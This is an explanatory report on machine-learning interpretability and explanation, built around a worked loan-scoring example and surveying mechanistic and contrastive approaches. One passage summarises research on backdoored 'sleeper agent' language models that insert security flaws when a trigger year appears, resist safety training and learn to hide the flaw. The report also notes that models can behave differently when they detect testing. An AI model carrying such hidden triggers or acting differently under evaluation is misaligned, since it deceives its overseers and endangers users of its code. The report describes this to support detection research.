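# How a model works and why it made a decision: frameworks for interpretability and explanation

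## Two questions about a trained model

A trained model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data. Engineers choose its general form but leave some numbers, called parameters, unset. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit past examples. Banks use trained models to score loan applications, physicists use them to sort particle collisions, and chatbots are trained models with billions of parameters. A model can be accurate even if nobody, including its engineers, can usefully explain what it does. Research that tries to provide such explanations is usually called interpretability or explainability.

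Someone who wants to understand a model may be asking either of two questions. An engineer who wants to know what procedure the model uses to turn inputs into outputs is asking a *how-question*. A customer who wants to know why the bank turned down a particular application is asking a *decision question*. A good answer to either question may not answer the other, and a model small enough to check by hand shows why.

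### One rule, two programs

Suppose that a bank's model looks at four yes/no features of an applicant, each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no: sufficient income (I), low debt (D), a clean credit history (H) and a guarantor (G), meaning someone who promises to repay if the applicant does not. Training has settled on a weight of 2 for income, a weight of 1 for each of the others, and a threshold of 3. The model approves an application exactly when

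2I + D + H + G ≥ 3.

Four yes/no features give 16 possible applicants, and the model approves eight of them. It approves seven of the eight applicants with sufficient income, because they need only one of the other three features. Applicants without sufficient income need all three, so the model approves only one of those eight.

An applicant with low debt and a clean history, but without sufficient income or a guarantor, has I=0, D=1, H=1 and G=0. The score is 2, one short of the threshold, so the model rejects the application.

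One reasonable answer to why the model rejected the application is that the applicant has neither sufficient income nor a guarantor. Those two facts guarantee a rejection, since the other two features can add at most 2 to the score. Logicians call such a set of facts a sufficient reason. Another answer, which serves as advice, is that either a guarantor or sufficient income would have brought approval, since a guarantor would have raised the score to 3 and sufficient income would have raised it to 4. Both answers depend only on which inputs lead to which outputs, so a clerk with no access to the bank's software could work them out by submitting trial applications and writing down the results.

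The formula leaves open how a computer arrives at the verdict. Program A follows the formula closely:

```
count = D + H + G
score = 2*I + count
approve if score ≥ 3, otherwise reject
```

Program B never adds anything up:

```
if I = 1: approve if D = 1 or H = 1 or G = 1, otherwise reject
if I = 0: approve if D = 1 and H = 1 and G = 1, otherwise reject
```

Given the rejected applicant, Program A counts two favourable features among debt, history and guarantor, adds nothing for income, and compares the total of 2 with 3. Program B checks income first, moves to the stricter test because income is insufficient, and rejects because the guarantor is missing. It never computes a score. The two programs agree on all 16 inputs, so the clerk could not work out which one the bank runs from any number of trial applications.

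This difference may not matter to the applicant, but it matters to whoever has to change or repair the program. If the bank raises the threshold to 4, an engineer changes one number in Program A but has to rewrite both lines of Program B, so that applicants with sufficient income need two of the other features and applicants without it cannot qualify. The programs can also give different results on faulty data, which testing them on the 16 valid cases would not reveal. If someone types a 2 instead of a 1 in the rejected applicant's entry for low debt, Program A counts 3 and approves the loan, while Program B still finds no guarantor and rejects it.

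### Scope and subject matter

The contrast between "how the model works" and "why it decided this" mixes two distinctions. The first is scope. A question can concern a single input or every input the model could receive, and these are usually called *local* and *global* questions. The ISO/IEC technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) sorts methods for explaining trained models under these two headings. The second distinction is subject. A question can concern the model's behaviour, meaning which outputs go with which inputs, or the internal steps that lead from input to output. Either scope can go with either subject, which gives four kinds of question.

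| | One input (the rejected applicant) | All inputs (any applicant) |
|---|---|---|
| **Input-output behaviour** | What would have changed the verdict? Sufficient income would have, and so would a guarantor. | Whom does the model approve? Anyone with sufficient income and at least one other favourable feature, and anyone with all three of the others. |
| **Internal steps** | What produced this verdict? In Program A, a count of 2, nothing added for income, and a comparison with 3. In Program B, the test for insufficient income and a missing guarantor. | What procedure does the model follow? Program A counts, adds and compares with a threshold. Program B checks income and then applies one of two tests. |

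The answers about behaviour are the same for both programs, but the answers about internal steps differ. Decision questions fill the left-hand column and how-questions fill the bottom row, so they overlap in one cell, which covers the mechanism behind a single output. A model's *mechanism* is its internal parts and the steps by which they produce its behaviour. This overlap causes a lot of confusion because "how did the model reach this decision?" can be read as a question about the model or about the applicant.

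An accurate answer to it may still serve the applicant badly. The record of Program B's steps contains one failed check, the guarantor. A reader who saw only that record would correctly advise the applicant to find a guarantor, but would miss that sufficient income would also have worked. To learn that, the reader has to look at the line of the program that this application never reached, or run the program on an application with sufficient income.

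A look-up table is a more extreme case. The bank could store all 16 verdicts in a list and have the computer read off the matching line. Anyone can follow every step of that procedure, and the complete mechanism behind the rejection is that line 7 contains the word "reject". Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, observe that a look-up table allows only "point-wise explanations". The output is whatever value the table stores for that input, and the table has no simpler structure that would explain its behaviour in general. Someone who studied the 16 stored verdicts could notice that they fit a weighted sum, but this would be a discovery about the behaviour, since the computer doesn't add anything up when it reads a line.

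It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and read a description of a model's global behaviour as an explanation of how the model works. "Income counts for twice as much as a clean history" is a good summary of whom the bank approves, and it fits the verdicts of Program A and Program B equally well. But Program B never doubles anything, so the summary doesn't describe how it reaches its verdicts.

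All four kinds of question are harder to answer for a realistic model. With a hundred yes/no features instead of four, there would be about 10³⁰ different applicants, far too many to list, so people can only sample the model's global behaviour or reason about it. People may also be unable to follow the internal steps even when they can inspect them. Gambhir and colleagues make this point about deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of simple arithmetic. They write that anyone with the code and the parameters could in principle follow the calculation, just as one could in principle predict the output of a pseudo-random number generator, but that in practice nobody can. An outsider who can't see the code, as with a bank's private model, can answer only the questions about behaviour, and only if the bank allows trial applications.

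### Conflicting vocabulary

Authors disagree on what interpretability and explainability mean, so the words are unreliable labels for some of these questions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of the purpose for which people designed it. According to NIST, explainability can answer "how" the system made a decision, interpretability can answer "why", and transparency can answer "what happened". The computer scientist Zachary Lipton instead uses transparency to mean understanding the mechanism by which a model works.

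NIST does not always distinguish "how" from "why" in the same way. In that list of questions, both words apply to a decision, so both belong in the left-hand column of the table. A few sentences earlier, NIST advises organisations to address poor explainability by describing how their systems function, and poor interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction. There the difference is partly between a whole system and a single prediction. NIST's "why" also includes the decision's "meaning or context to the user", which information about the model's behaviour or internal steps cannot supply without some knowledge of the user.

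This last element comes from psychology. The NIST framework refers readers to an earlier NIST report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021). The report draws on a theory that people store information in several forms at once, from the exact details to a simple "gist", and prefer to decide using the simplest form that still makes a meaningful distinction. In the report, an explanation describes the process that generated an output, and an interpretation conveys what the output means for the person who has to act on it. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's program has detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

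In one of Broniatowski's examples, which is close to the loan case, an algorithm recommends turning down someone who has applied to rent a home. To explain the recommendation, an analyst puts the applicant's values into the model's equation (a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability) and finds that the probability of success is below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant looks like a risk because they have no rental history, so they should build one up. The explanation need not single out rental history, though an analyst who could read the equation might notice that this feature contributed most. In the terms of the table, Broniatowski's explanation is the mechanism behind a single output. The interpretation picks out a feature that mattered to that output and adds what people in the rental business know about tenants, which comes from outside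 the model.

Physicists who follow Gambhir and colleagues will use the two words almost the other way round. Gambhir and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output, and explainability as the ability to connect that understanding with existing knowledge of the subject. They point out that Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with the wrong value for the gravitational constant, because interpretability concerns the form of a model. Their example of an interpretable model that is not fully explainable is the formula astronomers fit to the density of dark matter halos, the invisible clouds of matter around galaxies. Astronomers know how each parameter changes the curve but not why the curve has that shape. In the bank's case, reading off the weights would be interpretability, and showing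 that the double weight on income agrees with what lenders know about who repays would be explainability. Gambhir and colleagues hold that some interpretation always has to come before explanation.

So Broniatowski would call the sum that Program A carries out for the rejected applicant an explanation, while Gambhir and colleagues would call it interpretation. They use "interpretability" to cover both internal steps and rough descriptions of how outputs depend on inputs, and they count methods that only vary the input and record the output among its tools.

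Other authors distinguish the two terms differently or not at all. Rogha (2023), in *Explain to Decide*, a survey of research on people who make decisions with AI assistance, assigns "why" to interpretability and "how" to explainability, as NIST does. But Rogha uses "why" for the relationship between inputs and outputs and "how" for the internal procedure, which is the distinction between the two rows of the table. The same passage cites Gilpin and colleagues, for whom an explanation answers a "why" question. Broniatowski quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls a model interpretable if its designers have restricted its form so that it is useful to someone or respects known facts about its subject. Explainability, in Rudin's usage, involves building a second model to account for an opaque one. By Rudin's definitions, the loan formula would count as interpretable, and the question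 of explainability would not arise.

In the textbook chapter *Interpretability*, Christoph Molnar uses "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms and reserves "explanation" for individual predictions. Molnar also quotes two definitions of interpretability that give different answers in the loan example. One defines it as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, and the other as the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. A clerk who had memorised the approval rule would predict all 16 verdicts correctly without knowing whether the computer was running Program A or Program B.

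On 9 December 2026, NIST released a draft of version 2.0 of its framework for public comment, titled SI Risk Management Framework (NIST, 2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term recent US government documents use for the technologies that agencies previously called artificial intelligence. OCC (2026), guidance for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, cites an executive order published in October 2026 for the new term. The definitions of "how" and "why" quoted here come from version 1.0.

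Because the established terms are used inconsistently, this report names each question after its subject. From here on, a how-question is about the procedure by which a model turns inputs into outputs. A decision question is about why one particular input received its output, whether the answer cites behaviour or internal steps. "Local" and "global" refer only to scope and imply nothing about mechanism. "Interpretability" and "explainability" are names for the research, or have the meaning used by the author under discussion. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" when it is true of the model. This report specifies each time whether that means the model's behaviour or its mechanism, because an explanation can be true of the behaviour and false of the mechanism. For example, "The model adds two points for sufficient income" is faithful to the behaviour of both programs, because it predicts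 every verdict correctly when combined with the other weights and the threshold, but it is faithful to the mechanism of Program A only.

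## The view that interpreting a model means knowing how it works

Many researchers hold that interpreting a model means learning the procedure that turns its inputs into outputs. They argue first that knowing this procedure lets someone work out the model's behaviour, but not the reverse. In the loan example, someone who has the text of Program B can work out all 16 verdicts, and from those can find every sufficient reason for a rejection and every change that would reverse one. Someone who has only the verdicts can't work back to Program B, because Program A gives the same ones.

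This argument assumes that someone can follow the mechanism, but nobody can follow a large network just by reading its parameters. Supporters of the view have therefore had to say what understanding a mechanism involves. Some want engineers to design models that people can understand without further analysis, while others try to work out what the parts of trained networks do.

### Lipton's levels of transparency

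In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) divided the field by two questions, "how does the model work?" and "what else can the model tell me?" Answering the first provides *transparency*, some understanding of the model's mechanism. An answer to the second is a *post-hoc explanation*, information that people draw from a model after training and that need not reveal its mechanism. Examples include a sentence that a second model writes to justify each output, a list of similar past cases, and a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output. Lipton calls the division useful but not absolute, since some post-hoc techniques try to establish what particular parameters do.

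Lipton describes transparency at three levels. A model has *simulatability* if a person can contemplate all of it at once, which in practice means taking an input and the parameters and working through every calculation in a reasonable time. The loan formula easily meets this standard, since it takes one doubling, three additions and a comparison. But a large model can need only a few steps to make one prediction. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, and a tree 20 yes/no questions deep can have more than a million endpoints, although any single prediction takes at most 20 answers. A loan officer could trace one applicant's path through such a tree without understanding the whole tree.

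*Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive meaning. In the loan formula, for example, the weight of 2 means that sufficient income counts for as much as any two of the other features. Lipton warns that such readings are fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, which add up weighted features as the loan formula does, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution even on data nobody has seen yet, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

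These levels do not support the common belief that linear models and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not. Lipton argues that a linear model with very many features, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact network. In the loan example, Program A compares a weighted sum with a threshold, which a single artificial neuron can also do. Program A therefore amounts to a neural network with one neuron, and anyone can follow it. Linear models also often need heavily engineered input features to match the accuracy of deep networks, and they lose decomposability as a result.

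Lipton accepts that transparency is not always worth having. A hospital that insists on models its doctors can follow may win their trust but give up predictions that would have improved care. But Lipton also gives a reason to distrust explanations produced after the fact. Researchers trained a second model to explain a game-playing program's moves by imitating explanations from human players. Its explanations could sound right regardless of what the program had actually done. Lipton compares this with admissions decisions that officials attribute to "leadership" or "originality" when the real cause is racial or gender discrimination.

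### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, bases a policy on this distrust. Rudin argues that for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, organisations should use models that are interpretable by design, rather than build black boxes and explain them afterwards. A model is interpretable by design if its form is restricted enough for people to read it.

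Part of Rudin's argument is that an explanation can misrepresent the model it explains. An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, Rudin says, nobody would need the black box. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and readers can't tell whether their case is one of those. Even a close imitation may rely on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that the score may depend only on things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. ProPublica's model could then roughly match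 COMPAS scores and still misdescribe how COMPAS computes them. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

This argument is strong against an explanation that stands in for the whole model, but it has less force against a narrower statement. For example, the loan applicant has neither sufficient income nor a guarantor, and this guarantees a rejection. That statement is exactly true of the loan model, and it doesn't imitate the model.

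The usual defence of black boxes is that they predict better. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, and offers this rule list as a rival to COMPAS:

```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male: predict arrest within two years
else if age is 21-23 and there are 2-3 prior offences: predict arrest
else if there are more than three prior offences: predict arrest
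else: predict no arrest
```

A person could have written it on a napkin, but it came from a machine learning algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

An extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error rate by at least λ. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) sets λ at 0.005, or half a percentage point, and compares the resulting rule lists with COMPAS on ProPublica's data. Over ten splits of the data, the rule lists predicted 66.5% of outcomes correctly and COMPAS 66.0%. The results varied by almost two percentage points from split to split, so the two are about equally accurate.

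COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error. If errors are independent across 130 entries, the figure is about 73%. A judge may also not realise that the COMPAS score ignores the seriousness of the current crime, whereas a reader of the rule list could see at once whether the list includes it.

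Both methods in the comparison are wrong about a third of the time, and both have much higher true and false positive rates for black people than for white people, so a readable model is not necessarily fair. COMPAS is also an unusual black box. Experts designed it without any standard machine learning algorithm, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could interpret the model if the company published it. The comparison shows that secrecy and 130 factors didn't make COMPAS more accurate, but it doesn't show that a rule list can replace a neural network.

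Rudin has better evidence for the wider claim. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. One team won a prize by submitting an interpretable model instead, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two kinds of model. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by reading the models, which helped them find and correct errors in the data.

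Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such cases. Many models usually fit a finite dataset about equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set, and if the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model simple enough to read. Rudin presents this as a likely explanation, not a theorem. Finding the simple model can be computationally hard and require expert knowledge of the subject.

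On this basis, Rudin suggests that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter rule, under which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. The stricter rule would probably keep black boxes out of such decisions almost entirely.

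One objection is that many tasks seem to have no readable model. A photograph consists of pixels rather than meaningful features like those in a loan file, and Rudin concedes that a short rule about a few pixels makes no sense. Rudin's answer is a network with an added final layer that compares parts of an image with stored examples. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training data. These networks have been about as accurate as the same networks without that layer. But ordinary network layers still compute the resemblance, so the reader learns that the model matched one head to another but not how it did so.

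Nobody has a rule list for translation, programming or open-ended conversation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods up to mid-2026, describes several attempts to make networks easier to interpret. One method forces most of a network's weights to zero during training, which leaves much smaller mechanisms to study but makes training unstable and hard to scale up. Another, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, replaces the weights with curves that researchers can plot and sometimes convert into formulas, but it is unproven at the scale of large language models. Anyone who wants to know how today's most capable models work therefore has to study networks that weren't designed to be easy to interpret.

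### What testing leaves open

Barez and colleagues argue that we need to know how a network works even if it passes many tests. They define behavioural interpretability as the study of a model through its inputs and outputs on a finite set of tests, and mechanistic interpretability as the study of the internal computations that produce the behaviour. Their argument depends largely on the set of tests being finite. The clerk could try all 16 loan applications, and after that the difference between Program A and Program B had no consequences for any valid applicant. With a language model, testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Two models may give the same answers on every test even though one has learned a general rule and the other a shortcut that happens to work on the test questions, and the difference will appear only after release.

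Tests of language models have further weaknesses. Test questions leak into the training data and inflate scores. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that models can do this without being trained or instructed to.

In the survey's main example, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against adversarial prompts often taught the models to conceal it better. Researchers later trained a *probe*, a small classifier applied to a network's internal values, that predicted almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour would appear.

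The experiment shows why the mechanism is useful evidence about inputs that nobody has tried. It doesn't show that behaviour and mechanism can differ forever without anyone noticing, because a tester who happened to try a prompt dated 2024 would also have discovered the problem. The experiment also shows a limit that Barez and colleagues point out: detecting the hidden behaviour did not remove it.

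### Features, circuits and patching

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. It repeats a popular comparison with reverse engineering, in which a programmer tries to recover a program's source code from its machine code alone.

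A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. For each input, every neuron takes on a number, its *activation*, which depends on the activations in earlier layers. The simplest plan would be to find out what each neuron stands for, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts have to share. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which here means patterns of activation, often spread over many neurons, that correspond to a concept. (In the loan model, "feature" means an input, such as low debt.)

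Barez and colleagues count a pattern as a feature only if it predicts the presence of a concept and influences the related behaviour. For example, researchers have found a pattern in language models that makes the model more likely to refuse a request when they strengthen it and less likely when they weaken it. Researchers have also extracted millions of candidate features from large models using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as combinations of a few patterns at a time.

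A *circuit* is a set of internal components and connections that researchers propose is responsible for some behaviour. A well-known example lets language models continue a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, the model should predict C. At each position, one component records the item just before it. Another uses those records to find the item that followed the earlier B, and copies it as the prediction.

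To test whether a component really contributes, researchers use *patching*. They run the model on an input, replace the component's value with one from another run (or with zero or an average), let the rest of the computation proceed, and see how the output changes. If M is some measure of the output, the effect of a component on input x is

effect(x) = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with the component's value replaced).

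This step separates mechanistic work from observation alone. A pattern of activation can accompany a behaviour without contributing to it, just as a kettle's light comes on when the water heats but doesn't heat it. Barez and colleagues call a method mechanistic only if it examines the model's internals and supports its causal claims with interventions such as patching.

### Causal abstraction

Patching can show that a component matters, but not what it computes. To find that out, researchers need to state a hypothesis as a program and test whether the network carries it out. *Causal abstraction* provides the test. Roughly, a simple program describes a network if matching interventions on both give matching results.

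Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, make this exact. They treat the network and the program as two systems of variables, each computed from others. An *alignment* pairs every variable in the program with its own group of neurons and leaves out any neurons that have no counterpart. It also says which activations of a group correspond to which value of the variable. With an alignment in place, an intervention on the network, such as fixing the activations of one group, translates into an intervention on the program. The program is an abstraction of the network under that alignment if

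τ(L with intervention i) = H with intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that the alignment can translate. Here L stands for all the values in the network and H for all the values in the program, τ translates the network's values into the program's, and ω translates interventions. Researchers should get the same result whether they intervene on the network and translate afterwards, or translate first and intervene on the program.

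Most activations that a researcher could invent would not correspond to any value in the program, so the usual test, an *interchange intervention*, takes its replacement activations from real runs. Researchers run the network on a base input but replace the activations of one group of neurons with those from a run on a different input, called the source. They then make the corresponding swap in the program and compare its output with the network's.

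Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this on a small puzzle. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious program checks each pair and compares the results. The researchers built a network by hand in which four neurons encode whether the first pair matches and four others encode whether the second does. Suppose the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". In the source input, square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the first pair doesn't match. When the first four neurons take their activations from the source, the network answers "true", as if neither pair in the base matched. The program does the same when its first check takes the source's value. With three shapes there are 81 inputs and 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source, and a computer check confirmed that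 the network and the program always agree.

The researchers also trained a network on the puzzle, but they could not tell by looking at its weights whether it used this program. The trained network did not have separate neurons for each check, so they could match the program to it only after a search found suitable combinations of neurons.

### Telling the two loan programs apart

The same kind of swap shows which program the bank runs. The base is the rejected applicant, who has low debt and a clean history but neither sufficient income nor a guarantor. The source is an applicant with low debt, a clean history and a guarantor.

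In Program A, the value to swap is the number of favourable features among debt, history and guarantor, which is 2 for the base and 3 for the source. Replacing 2 with 3 makes the score 2 × 0 + 3 = 3, and the program approves. If M is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, the patching formula gives an effect of 0 − 1 = −1.

Program B's internal values are the results of two tests rather than a count. One test checks whether the applicant has at least one of the three features, and the other checks whether the applicant has all three. Suppose Program B always runs both tests and then uses the result that applies to the applicant's income. Running both doesn't change any verdict. Swapping in the source applicant's "all three" result turns the base applicant's rejection into an approval. Swapping in the "at least one" result changes nothing, because the base applicant already passes that test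 and Program B doesn't use it for people without sufficient income.

The contrast is sharper with a second base, an applicant with sufficient income and nothing else. This applicant also scores 2, so both programs reject the application. The table shows the verdict after each swap, using the same source as before.

| Rejected applicant | Program A, count swapped | Program B, "all three" swapped | Program B, "any one" swapped |
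|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt and clean history only | Approve (0 + 3 = 3) | Approve | Reject |
| Sufficient income only | Approve (2 + 3 = 5) | Reject | Approve |

An engineer who suspected the bank was running Program A would look for one internal value that acts as the count. In Program A, swapping that value should reverse both rejections. In Program B, neither test result reverses both rejections when swapped, so the engineer can rule out Program A, which the clerk could not do with any number of trial applications.

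The engineer might try to save the hypothesis by treating Program B's two test results as a single unit. Swapping both results at once does reverse both rejections. But the pair of results is the same for someone with one of the three features as for someone with two, so it can't represent a count. It can represent only whether the person has none, some or all of the features. A program that used this coarser value would be an abstraction of both Program A and Program B. Intervention therefore separates the two programs, provided the hypothesis is detailed enough to distinguish them.

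### How far the methods reach

Researchers do not expect a short program to match a large language model exactly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes mechanistic work on such models as a search for approximate causal abstraction. One measure that Geiger and colleagues discuss is the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same output. A score of 100% does not guarantee that the full definition is met, because the definition also requires the internal values to correspond. Program B's pair of test results would score 100% as a stand-in for the count.

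Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. Some of the rest comes from backup components, which can also hide another component's importance by taking over when researchers disable it. Finding circuits now takes much less computation. An early automated method tested connections one at a time, running the model again for each. A later one estimates the effect of every connection from two runs and one backward calculation, although it can miss effects that depend on several connections together. Most of these methods still explain how a model produces a single token (a word or piece of a word), while a plan or a deception may unfold over thousands of tokens.

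Knowing where a mechanism is doesn't guarantee control over it. An intervention that changes a behaviour in one setting may fail in another, and instructing the model in its prompt often works better than altering its activations. Barez and colleagues say that many researchers assume mechanistic understanding makes AI systems safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. They recommend quick behavioural tests for finding problems, and slower internal analysis for questions those tests can't answer, such as whether a model lacks a dangerous capability or just hasn't shown it yet.

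## The view that a decision can be explained without opening the model

On a second view of explanation, explaining a decision means showing how it depended on the facts of the case, and the model's internal steps can stay unknown. Telling the rejected loan applicant that they had neither sufficient income nor a guarantor therefore properly explains the decision. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, holds that explaining a model's behaviour doesn't strictly require knowing all the weights and dependencies inside it.

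People already accept this kind of explanation from each other. If a human loan officer had turned down the same application and given the same two reasons, nobody would have asked to examine the officer's brain. Lipton observes that people's explanations are unlikely to reveal the algorithms by which their brains work, and that the process that makes a decision may be distinct from the one that explains it. If people are interpretable at all, it is only in the sense that they can give such explanations, which are still useful. In one of Lipton's examples, a student asks an adviser where to submit a paper. A few words of reasoning might let the student combine the adviser's knowledge with their own, which the name of a conference alone doesn't.

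### Explaining at the level of reasons

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli presumes that when a model takes over a job that a person used to do, such as assessing prisoners for parole, the same standard of explanation should apply to both. Officials explain their decisions by citing what they believed and what they were trying to achieve. A council that bans tall buildings explains its decision better by publishing the two or three considerations that mattered to the majority than by scanning its members' brains during the vote. As with a brain scan, a complete record of a deep network's operations would not show most people why it reached a decision. Zerilli therefore sees no reason to demand more of the network than of the official, unless the case has some special feature.

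The argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of how people predict behaviour. Someone playing a chess computer could try to predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. Zerilli claims only that attributing beliefs to models can help people predict what they will do, not that models literally have beliefs. For a network that scores prisoners for risk, the useful "beliefs" would be generalisations from its training data, for example that a serious offence by someone above a certain age indicates high risk.

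An explanation of this kind has to be short enough to understand and let people predict the model's outputs much better than chance, including on new inputs. Neither condition is enough alone. A perfect copy of the network would predict every score without explaining any of them. Zerilli argues that an explanation that meets both conditions is often enough for someone with the relevant expertise to judge whether a decision was justified. For example, if a risk score turned out to depend on a prisoner's Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for union picketing, a lawyer could challenge the score without knowing anything about the network's layers.

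Zerilli and Rudin disagree about a real case of this sort. Rudin objects to explanations that cite race when the model's inputs are age and criminal history. Zerilli agrees that such an explanation would be somewhat misleading, but thinks it is valuable if it predicts the scores accurately, because it reflects a real correlation that discrimination has helped to produce. Which of them is right depends on what the reader wants to do. The explanation would help someone investigating whom the scores disadvantage, but not a defendant trying to correct a wrong entry in their file, because the file has no entry for race.

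Zerilli also accepts that reasons are sometimes not enough. Engineers need to know about a system's design to repair a malfunction. A reason can also be accurate but baffling, as when a model associated asthma with a better chance of surviving pneumonia. The association was real, but only because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A doctor who knew only that the model relied on this association could not have known whether to follow its advice. Halina (2023), in *Intentional and mechanistic explanation in the context of AI*, discusses explanation by reasons alongside the mechanistic accounts that are popular in the philosophy of science. Advocates of explanation by reasons recommend it where AI replaces human decision-makers.

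### "Why this rather than that?"

Zerilli's conditions don't specify which reasons to give. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out what people expect from an explanation. The most important finding for this view is that explanations are *contrastive*. People generally want to know why one event happened rather than another, which is usually the one they had expected. Miller calls the event that happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*.

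The foil determines which answer is right. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. The same applies to the loan model. If the rejected applicant asks why the bank didn't approve the application, the answer mentions both income and the guarantor. If the applicant asks why the bank approved a neighbour who also lacks sufficient income but has low debt, a clean history and a guarantor, the answer is the guarantor alone, because income doesn't distinguish the two. Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, likewise note that asking why a model made a decision calls for a different explanation from asking why it treated two similar cases differently.

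Contrastive questions are also easier to answer. Miller imagines a program that identifies insects and spiders in photographs. To explain why it labelled an image a beetle rather than a spider, someone need only point out that the animal has six legs. A full account would also have to cover its eyes, wings and lack of a stinger. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Zachary Lipton quoted above) made the general point, repeated in *Explainable AI* (2017), that someone can answer a contrastive question completely without knowing all the causes of the event.

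Miller's other findings also favour short answers. Explanations are *selected*, because people pick one or two causes from a very long list. An adult can tell a child why a bouncing ball comes to rest without going back to the Big Bang. Explanations are also *social*, because the explainer chooses what to say based on what the listener already seems to believe. Miller concludes that showing someone a chain of causes does not by itself explain anything to them. By that standard, a printout of every step in Program B would only be raw material for an explanation.

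Not everyone accepts that all explanations are contrastive. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber recognise plain questions of fact, which people tend to ask out of curiosity and whose answers need an unbroken causal chain. A question about how a model works is much closer to this type. Foils also cause a practical difficulty because people often leave them unstated. Reading "why P?" as "why P rather than not P?" doesn't help, because answering that would still require all the causes of P. With a loan the foil is usually obvious, but in other settings the system would have to ask the user or guess.

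Miller treats explanations as information about causes, but Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that machine learning systems are best thought of as mathematical objects, so explanations of their outputs are non-causal. The loan case fits this description well, because the applicant's score of 2 is less than 3 regardless of the order in which a computer works it out. If Buijsman is right, an account of how outputs depend on inputs can leave out the steps in between without being an incomplete causal explanation.

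### Searching for the nearest different outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the contrastive question into a calculation. A typical explanation in their approach is that the bank refused someone a loan because their income was £30,000, and would have offered one if their income had been £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and argued that none of these aims depends on describing the model's internal logic.

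To find such a statement, a computer searches for an altered input x′ that is as close as possible to the real input x but receives a chosen output y′. It looks for the x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f is the model. The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and the second is the distance between the altered input and the real one. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. The computer solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the desired one.

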